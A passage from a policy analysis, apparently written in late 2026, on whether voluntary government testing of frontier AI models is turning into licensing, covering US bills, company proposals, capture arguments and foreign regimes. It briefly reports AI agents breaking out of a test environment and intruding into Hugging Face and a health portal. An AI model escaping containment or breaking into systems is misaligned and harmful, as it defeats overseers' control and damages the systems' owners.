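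| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large developers | Developers, with private auditors for the largest | No | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | Up to $10 million a day for violating an order | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Frontier models | Private verifiers | No | — | — | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | AI companies' systems | — | — | A person using the switch | — | Not passed |
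| Third Way memo (August 2026) | Frontier models, by training volume and capability | CAISI or private verifiers | Yes | The body that vets the model | — | Think tank proposal |

The penalties differ more than the waiting periods do. A company that barely reaches the FRONTIER Act's top tier, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day. Warner's minimum fine would be about 2 per cent of that, the minimum in the 2025 bill about 22 per cent, and the maximum for violating an emergency order more than double. If a court imposed only the minimum, a company competing closely with rivals might well skip Warner's 21 days and pay the fine, so the main deterrent in his bill would be the demand to withdraw the model.

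### What supporters think voluntary testing cannot do

The main argument for compulsory testing is that a voluntary scheme reaches only the developers who agree to it. Just Security complained that such a scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", such as a reckless company, one controlled by a foreign adversary, or one that cooperates today but later changes its mind. Sexton also objected that companies are free to walk away, and thought that Americans would not accept this for cars, medicines or nuclear energy.

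The last of Just Security's examples is the most convincing, because Anthropic did much the same when it kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. No leading company is known to have refused the American testers. A developer from a foreign adversary is a harder case than the argument implies, because Congress can fine a company that does business in the United States but can do little about one that posts its model on a foreign website.

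Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill in September 2026. In a letter that Solender obtained, they cited recent cases of AI agents breaking into public websites and systems, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". This is a good argument for government testing, which CAISI already does. To justify making it compulsory, the senators would also need to show that companies were withholding models or information the testers needed.

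Sexton also objected that the government had shut off only one of two models he considered similar in capability, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. He argued that such improvised decisions look political even when they are not, and that customers cannot rely on them. Warner and four other Democratic senators made a similar complaint in August. Warner's office called the administration's oversight "chaotic" and "opaque" in the headline of its statement.

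A compulsory test would not have prevented the Fable episode, because the government already had access to the model before the launch. There was no rule on what officials could do with such a discovery, or what evidence they needed to act. The FRONTIER Act addresses that problem without requiring government tests. Warner's July bill makes testing compulsory but does not change the Commerce Department's export powers.

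Sexton wants a rule for the release decision itself, so his scheme amounts to a licence. He denies wanting to give the government "a standing veto", and says it already has one. But if a model that fails the review cannot go on sale, whoever runs the review has a veto over it. He would soften this by making each decision temporary and reversible where possible, publishing as much of the reasoning as possible, and giving the defenders of critical infrastructure access to a model first.

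Sexton also accepts the usual objections to direct government approval, that it could be slow and misused for political ends. Private auditors might be quicker and more independent of the White House, but they would find it harder to use classified information. Sexton does not choose between the two approaches. He thinks CAISI would need at least $100 million a year under either one, and he puts its budget at $15 million. If Congress made testing compulsory without providing that money, developers might have to wait for a test, and the wait could hold up releases as effectively as a veto.

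### Which of these grew out of the voluntary programme?

The evidence that voluntary testing leads to licensing is mixed. If it did, the proposals that require permission would likely build on CAISI's work or on the June order. The 2023 framework came almost a year before the first testing agreements, so it cannot have resulted from them. The 2025 bill came after the agreements, but it would set up a separate programme at the Energy Department and does not mention CAISI. Its sponsors had wanted a licence before any voluntary programme existed, so they would probably have proposed a similar bill without one.

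Warner's July bill looks more like the June order, because both give the NSA weeks of early access to models. It also replaces "may" with "must", the change critics of the order feared. But it would use an NSA security centre already established in an intelligence law, and it still directs the agency to draw on resources from Biden's defunct 2023 order, so part of the text seems to predate Trump's order. The order may have made the rest easier to propose, since Warner could present it as a firmer version of something a Republican president had already accepted.

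The FRONTIER Act takes little from either source. Its safety plans, audits and incident reports resemble those in the state laws it would override. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois. The emergency orders could be a response to the events of June, since the exclusivity clause fits them so well, but the sponsors could also have wanted such a power regardless of those events.

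The two outside proposals draw most on the voluntary system. Just Security would base a compulsory regime on the classified benchmark in Trump's order. Sexton would let CAISI decide which models are safe to release, and calls it "an obvious choice" because it already evaluates them. Critics feared that voluntary testing would become mandatory in this way, but so far the suggestion has come more from commentators than from members of Congress. Klobuchar may be an exception, because she wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

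### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democratic leaders will decide which bills get hearings and votes, and Cruz will lose the chair of the committee that handled most of the Senate's work on AI. The change also removes House Speaker Mike Johnson as an obstacle. Johnson, a Republican, said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". According to Solender, Lieu privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House.

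A new majority still cannot pass a licensing law by itself. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and any senator, including Cruz, can block a request for unanimous consent. The larger obstacle is President Trump, who in September dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

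That makes compulsory access or an emergency power more likely than a licence. Republicans have sponsored bills of both kinds, and Trump's officials have already used emergency measures against a model. A law that made every developer wait for approval would be harder to enact, because Trump would have to sign a requirement that his June order expressly disclaimed.

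## Do the leading AI companies want licensing, and would it protect them from rivals?

The heads of several leading AI companies have asked for a body that could stop a model's release, and some would extend that power to training. Critics suspect them of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it covers instead of the public. These critics think a licence would mainly keep out smaller competitors, but that depends a good deal on which developers would need one.

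### Altman and Microsoft in 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government might combine "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities, according to The Washington Times (2023). Because he included development, such a licence could have stopped a company from training a model, not just from selling it. He also proposed a new agency that could take a licence away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, praised Altman's willingness to commit to specific action. Four months later, Blumenthal and Senator Hawley published their own licensing framework.

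Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, made a similar request nine days after the hearing, when its president set out a plan for regulation (Smith, 2023, in *Governing AI*). GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* lists licensing for powerful foundation models, the large models on which other products run, among the plan's main points. In September Microsoft endorsed Blumenthal and Hawley's plan, under which an independent body could have refused a licence. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) called their licensing regime "a sensible balance". By October Microsoft wanted a coordinated global licensing regime, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023).

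Microsoft has recently been vaguer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI business, said around the start of December 2026 that "there is no path forward without regulation", which could mean almost anything from incident reports to a licence.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026

Anthropic came to the idea later. Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. So Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

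Because of Mythos, Amodei concluded that disclosure was no longer enough. In June 2026 he proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified outside tester would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four dangers and protect it from political favouritism.

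In the same essay, he complained that new drugs take seven or eight years to get through regulation, partly because regulators expect most of them to fail. He addressed the apparent contradiction by arguing that AI itself needs more oversight, while medicines discovered with AI need a faster route to patients. But he did not explain what would stop an AI regulator from developing the same habits.

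In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The industry would provide most of the AI body's money, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The same commission would supervise the AI body, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2026) relayed.

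Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would at first give the body their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, a change he thought "could quickly follow". Poynton and others had warned that voluntary testing would lead to such a requirement, and Hassabis was recommending it. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew, although he did not say that it could order one company to stop a training run. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described the body as a watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models.

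Two days later, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on bodies that could limit access to models they considered too dangerous. All three preferred a national system to a patchwork of state rules.

### The proposals of November 30

In June, Amodei asked only for government power over deployment. By November, he had outlined a possible federal law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his demand that the government be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments". He also added "other key national security risks" to the dangers that the tests would cover, which makes the power harder to limit. But officials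 would have to follow a defined process, so that they could not make arbitrary decisions in secret.

Under the same law, a developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the period as 60 to 90 days. The aim is to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, but he seems to have changed his mind about the states. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he now wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

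On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable "superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options.

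Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that did not. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could withdraw a licence. The November proposal is stricter about what companies may build but much less specific about who would enforce the rule. Altman may still want the agency, but the November text does not give anyone the power to stop a model.

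| Proposal | Could someone stop a release? | Could someone stop a training run? | Which developers or models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Yes, a licensing agency | Yes, since the licence covered development | Those above a threshold of capabilities |
| Microsoft, September 2023 | Yes, an independent oversight body | Left open | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses |
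| Amodei, June 2026 | Yes, the government | Not proposed | Models above a computing threshold |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Yes, once the tests became compulsory | Only through a coordinated slowdown | Models that reach a benchmark, open or closed |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes, the government | Yes, the government | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Nobody named | Nobody named | Frontier developers |

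### How a licence could protect its holders

VandeHei and Allen find it remarkable that companies are "begging" for limits on competition, because businesses have usually fought such limits. Lyons is less surprised, and in his AEI article he quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that in utility industries "regulation has often been sought because of the inconvenience of competition". He does not doubt that Altman's worries about safety are sincere, but a sincere request can still produce a rule that suits the person making it.

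The argument starts with costs that are no lower for smaller companies. A developer has to pay for tests, documents and lawyers before it earns anything from the model. Anthropic or OpenAI can spread the expense over millions of customers, while a start-up may have to raise the money from investors.

If some start-ups cannot afford licensing, fewer companies enter the market. The remaining companies must all meet the same requirements, which makes their products more alike and gives them fewer ways to compete. Lyons expects this to create a "competitive moat" around the companies that already have licences.

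These companies can then influence the standard. Regulators need technical advice, and the people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the developers. An established company might recommend a test it already runs or a safeguard its products already have. It could do so honestly, since people tend to think well of their own methods.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, applied the first part of the argument to Amodei's November plan, which he called "regulatory capture". He wrote that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models, but he thought the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks had been suspicious of Anthropic for some time. After a researcher's resignation from the company prompted new calls for reform, he suggested in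 September that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

An example with invented numbers shows why Sacks mentioned the single family of models. If reviewing a model costs $1 million, a laboratory that earns $10 billion from one model pays 0.01 per cent of that revenue. A company that builds 200 custom models for business customers and earns $500,000 from each would pay twice what it earns if each model needed its own review.

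### Would small developers need a licence?

Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so the second company would probably not need any reviews. Hassabis explicitly exempts models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The agency Altman proposed in 2023 would have licensed only efforts above a certain scale. Sacks has a good objection to a law that covers every model, but none of these leaders has proposed one.

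He would have a stronger case if a custom model had the same legal status as the model it was built on. Many businesses start with a powerful open-weight model and train it a little further on their own data. A rule that included the computing used to train the original model would treat the result as a frontier model, even if the business had added almost nothing. A law could avoid this by counting only the additional training, but a small amount of training that removed the model's safeguards might then escape review.

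VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these smaller models because people can download them and remove their protections. If small models are dangerous enough to need a licence, Sacks is right to expect the rules to spread to small companies. Exempting small models would protect competition, but the law would then not cover a danger that its supporters take seriously.

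Exemptions for smaller companies can also weaken over time. Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a training run that size costs $100 million today. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $12.5 million in six years. A company that was far too small to be covered when the law passed would then need a licence without having grown. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by reserving its heavier duties for companies with very large budgets, whereas the 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would require Congress to approve any change in its threshold.

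Hassabis would have his standards body update its benchmarks regularly, so that the rules followed the frontier. This would protect the fast followers, companies that match the leaders' abilities some months later at lower cost. But a model that can break into a bank is still dangerous after a better one exists. If officials require a licence because of what a model can do, they have no obvious reason to excuse a company that builds the same thing a year later. The safety argument therefore supports a fixed threshold, which smaller firms gradually reach.

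Open-weight developers would face a harder problem than the cost of a test. When officials objected to Fable, Anthropic put a new classifier in front of the model and returned it to the market. A company that publishes its weights cannot do this, because users can run the model without the classifier. It also could not comply with an order to reverse a release, which Amodei's June plan would allow officials to issue. If passing the test depended on such safeguards, an open-weight frontier model might fail no matter how much money its developer had.

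That would remove some of the cheapest competition for companies that sell access to closed models. It could still be the right decision for a dangerous model because nobody can take back released weights, which is also why the test is hard to satisfy. Hassabis would at least give open-source developers seats on the board.

### What a delay does to the leaders

The leading companies would bear the delays first, which counts against the idea that they want rules only for others. Constantin reports that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September, when one of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, and that the company says this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for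 research meant to make later models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. Amodei called these steps experiments, so Anthropic could abandon them.

A company that already accepts delays has a commercial reason to want a law that imposes them on its competitors. OpenAI openly argues that careful laboratories will fall behind without shared rules. Anthropic already gives outside evaluators access similar to what its own employees have, so a law requiring such access would require little more of it. The companies with the most to lose from such a law may be other large developers that have done less, rather than start-ups.

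Whether a waiting period protects the leader depends on how the law defines the models that must wait. Suppose one company finishes a model on January 1 and a rival finishes an equally capable one on April 1, 90 days later. The law makes the first company wait 60 days, until March 2, before using its model for research. If the rival also has to wait 60 days, it can start on May 31, and the gap remains 90 days. But if only a model more capable than any existing one has to wait, the rival can start on April 1, and the leader's advantage shrinks to 30 days.

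Amodei describes the models that would have to wait as those with "significantly greater capabilities", which could fit either version. The choice between the two matters a great deal to Anthropic, because Amodei says the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

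This kind of self-interest does not explain why Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay when their own companies were behind. They may have expected to catch up, wanted to spend less on competing, or been frightened. VandeHei and Allen relay an Axios report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees who say this are arguing against their own financial interest, because they own shares in these companies.

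Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei published his November plan, Parekh reports. Investors may have thought the rules would protect the company, but one morning's trading is poor evidence of why they bought.

Amodei's proposed measures against China would protect the leading companies more directly than licensing would. He wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Distillation is one of the quickest ways to stay close behind the leaders. Restricting it would protect their investment even if no American company needed a licence, though there are also security reasons for doing so.

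### Who would write and run the tests?

The capture argument's concern about companies writing the standard applies most clearly to Hassabis's plan. The industry would provide most of the testing body's money, and the first tests would come from consultations with the companies that had to pass them. Hassabis wants the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, partly so that developers cannot train their models to do well on known questions.

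This could make the tests too easy for established companies as well as too hard for newcomers. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) compares private AI testers to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which gave high grades to bad securities while taking money from the banks that issued them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an independent organisation with a long tradition of testing how products fail. Lorica is cautious about new regulation and accepts that officials will need technical help from the AI laboratories, but he does not want the AI laboratories to write their own rules. Amodei would let either a government agency or licensed private organisations do the testing, so the same conflict of interest could arise under his plan.

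Some critics who distrust the companies still want regulation. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, and considers the present lack of restraint the worst option. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. These critics see the danger of capture as a reason for Congress to write the rules itself.

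Lyons does not estimate what compliance would cost, although his conclusion depends on it. A few million dollars would mean little to a company spending hundreds of millions on a training run, but could put a small one out of business. The effect on small companies would also depend on how the government charged for the tests. If ten developers shared Sexton's $100 million annual budget for CAISI equally, each would pay $10 million. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. The government could remove this difference by setting fees in proportion to revenue or by funding the tests itself.

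Established companies can also benefit from an informal process. The developers of the genetically modified purple tomato had to find out for themselves what a successful application looked like, while a large company that had applied before would already have known. Similarly, a start-up that reaches the AI frontier may have to learn the White House's unpublished framework from officials or competitors.

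## Has any other government moved from voluntary testing to approval?

No other major government appears to have turned voluntary model testing into a requirement for approval. China requires approval in practice, and India asked for it for two weeks in 2024, but neither had a voluntary testing programme first. The European Union, South Korea and three American states have passed binding rules for developers of the most capable models, but none of these rules requires approval before a model is released.

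Britain is the closest parallel to the United States. Its testing institute relies on companies' consent, and its governing party promised before taking office to regulate those companies.

### Britain's voluntary access

The British government founded what is now UK AISI in 2023. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, several leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. No statute backs that agreement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of the House of Commons, points out that UK AISI is not a regulator. A company can withhold a new model from the institute, stay silent about an incident, or ignore the institute's findings if its own assessment is more favourable.

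Anthropic's refusal to give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 showed how fragile this was. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that it was the first time the company had left the British testers out of its pre-release evaluations.

Anthropic's decision may not have been entirely its own. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic that same month to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had checked them. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, made the stronger claim that the Trump administration had blocked access for every testing body outside the United States. Neither account establishes that the request came before Anthropic's decision. If it did, Anthropic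 would have been choosing between two governments, so the episode would be weak evidence about whether a company can safely refuse a government tester.

On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access and had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to arrange this. But when a reporter asked whether the deal would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On December 3 a Foreign Office minister told the House of Commons that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

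British testing is still voluntary after three years, and in September the main danger was that it would stop, because a request from a foreign government could end UK AISI's access. The critics in Washington had the opposite worry, that a tester would gain too much power over companies.

### The British law that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate requirements. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would follow within a year and would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Kyle was openly promising what American critics feared, though compulsory testing would still not have amounted to licensing. The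 government did not introduce a bill within that year.

The subject came up again in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The same day, Howse reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security (*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026).

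The UK government then tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing a repeat. Later regulations would settle the details after consultation with industry.

The opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) gives a more alarming account of the same clause. Smith writes that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that do not comply. A developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relies on its model.

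The two descriptions are compatible, because a clause with a narrow purpose can still be worded broadly, and nobody can judge how much it covers until the regulations exist. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would at most make testing compulsory.

The business committee wanted much more. It found ten gaps in British law, including no statutory power to get access to models, no requirement for safety evidence before release, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. A duty to provide evidence and a power to halt deployment are each well short of a licence, but together they could become one if a developer had to wait until somebody accepted its evidence.

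On December 6 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected the idea of a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He said it would be counter-productive and that no country could pass such a law alone. He worried that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) also quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials feared, more specifically, that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator, according to a *Guardian* report relayed by Constantin.

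So the voluntary programme has become a reason not to legislate. British ministers argued that they might lose voluntary access if they passed a law. The FDA reached a similar position on genetically modified food, but its officials decided that a rule might be unnecessary because everyone already took part.

Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites, helps show how realistic that fear is. It found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU, unlike Britain, has a law on these models. If that law explains the whole difference, it accounts for about 4 releases in every 100, and the other 7 must have some other cause, such as data protection rules or a company's decision to launch at home first. Delayed or withheld releases are a problem for anyone waiting for a model,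 but a much smaller one than losing access to the frontier.

The comparison supports Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee and says Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. But it doesn't fully address the officials' worry about access before release, because a company could stop sending unreleased models to UK AISI and still sell to British customers. A statute could forbid that, but the developer might then face a conflicting request from the White House, and it is not obvious that it would follow British law.

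For now the British government is seeking international agreement. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for countries to agree on four "guardrails" for AI and wants safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. UK AISI is to publish details of new international technical standards for discussion. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, wants testing before release to become the norm, but none of these proposals yet obliges developers to do anything.

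### The European Union's duties and its power to withdraw a model

The EU moved in the reverse order. It passed the AI Act in 2024, then published a voluntary code in July 2025 explaining how developers could comply with the Act.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the act's two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Providers of models trained with at least 10^23 computing operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model reaches 10^25 operations, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can put a smaller model in the upper tier if it considers the model dangerous enough.

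The number of models covered depends heavily on the threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that about 18 models were above 10^25 operations and only three were above 10^26, the figure most American bills use. These counts omit models whose developers disclose too little for an estimate, so the true numbers were probably higher.

None of the four duties requires an outsider to approve or even test the model, since the provider may do the evaluation itself. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold, or once it becomes clear that it will. That can happen during training, so officials may know about a model months before its release. The provider does not have to wait for a reply.

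The voluntary code goes further than the act on testing. Companies that sign it agree to have outside evaluators examine their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Industry groups complained that this exceeded what the act requires. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the working group on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

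Meta refused to sign. It could still offer models in Europe, but it had to comply with the act and would have to show its compliance in some other way. The Commission said that companies that had not signed the code might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. This is a mild form of the pressure that Poynton described, except that the EU announced it in advance and based it on a statute.

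The Commission also has a power that no American testing body has. Under Article 92 of the act, it can evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, including the source code, if the provider's information is insufficient or the act's scientific panel warns of a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first talk to the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider offers in those talks binding. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

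A "request" backed by that sort of penalty is effectively a demand. But Article 93 does not require approval, because a model stays on the market unless officials act against it. Elsewhere in the same act, the EU does use something like preclearance, requiring certain high-risk products to have a certificate from an outside body before sale, but its legislators did not apply that rule to frontier models.

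These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use them. A cautious company might start asking for informal reassurance before each launch, which could gradually come to resemble approval. But the early signs point towards too little contact with regulators, and the system is some way from controlling releases. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian health portal in June. The article blames this at least partly on uncertainty about which incidents the act covers.

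### China's filing system

China is the only large country where a developer regularly needs the state's agreement before offering a model to the public. The registration that Loesel described was compulsory from the start.

Rules that took effect in March 2022 required certain internet platforms to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days after launching the service. In August 2023 the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services added a security assessment. Carvao explains that it applies to generative services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". Regulators can apply those phrases to almost any public chatbot. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in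 China.

A technical standard of February 2024 describes the assessment. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement against the state to discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. A third set of at least 500 contains questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. This stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The developer sends its results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests before the national office decides.

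This is formally a filing, but in practice a public service cannot launch until the regulator issues a filing number, so Loesel has good reason to call the system licensing. Many companies still launched services under it. The regulator reported that 302 generative services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

It took about 18 months for a duty to inform officials after a launch to become a need to satisfy them before it.

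In China, voluntary testing for the dangers that concern CAISI and UK AISI came after the compulsory content review. In December 2024, when the review had been running for more than a year, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments, including red-team testing, through an industry alliance.

### India's two weeks of permission

India required government permission without first trying voluntary testing. On March 1, 2024, its technology ministry told internet platforms in an advisory that they needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before making "under-testing" or unreliable AI models available to Indian users. The platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report within 15 days on what they had done to comply.

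The ministry had no testing programme for this to grow out of, and India did not announce an AI safety institute until January 2025. The immediate cause seems to have been political. In February Google's Gemini had answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, had accused the company of breaking Indian law.

Start-up founders and investors protested at once, including Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Chandrasekhar answered on March 4 that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. He also called permission and labelling an insurance policy for platforms, which users could otherwise sue. Companies file voluntarily with CFIUS for much the same reason, but the advisory did not say that permission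 would give a platform any legal protection.

On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version kept the labels and dropped the need for permission.

The requirement was easy to withdraw because little had been set up to run it. The ministry had not said which office would decide, what a model had to demonstrate or how long an answer would take, and lawyers doubted that an advisory could create a duty to seek permission. No staff had jobs that depended on the system, and no company had spent money qualifying under it. A government that has run a testing programme for years would have more to build on and more people with a reason to keep the requirement. The Indian case shows that a government can demand permission without a voluntary stage and that quick protest can undo the demand. It doesn't show whether voluntary testing makes such a demand more likely.

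### Japan, Singapore and South Korea

All three countries set up AI safety institutes in 2024, and all had encouraged companies to evaluate their systems voluntarily.

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote research and use of the technology. Businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the law contains no penalties. Japan's institute publishes voluntary guides to evaluation and red-team testing.

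In 2022 Singapore introduced AI Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit, and later added tools for testing large language models. In 2025 it ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers. Each step widened the testing but kept it voluntary. Most of these tests cover applications, such as a bank's chatbot, so they are weaker evidence about frontier models.

South Korea moved to binding duties. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires, among other things, that developers of very large systems (those trained with at least 10^26 operations) identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is very small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

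A less prominent part of the Korean law is more relevant to Poynton's argument. Under it, companies should try to obtain outside certification before offering "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in fields such as health care and energy. Public bodies are to give preference to certified products when they buy. Certification is optional, but companies that want government customers have a reason to get it. Poynton expected government purchasing to create the same incentive in the United States, and South Korea has put it in a statute. The provision covers particular uses of AI, though, and does not control the release of general-purpose models.

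### The American states

California came closest among the states to controlling releases, with a bill called SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

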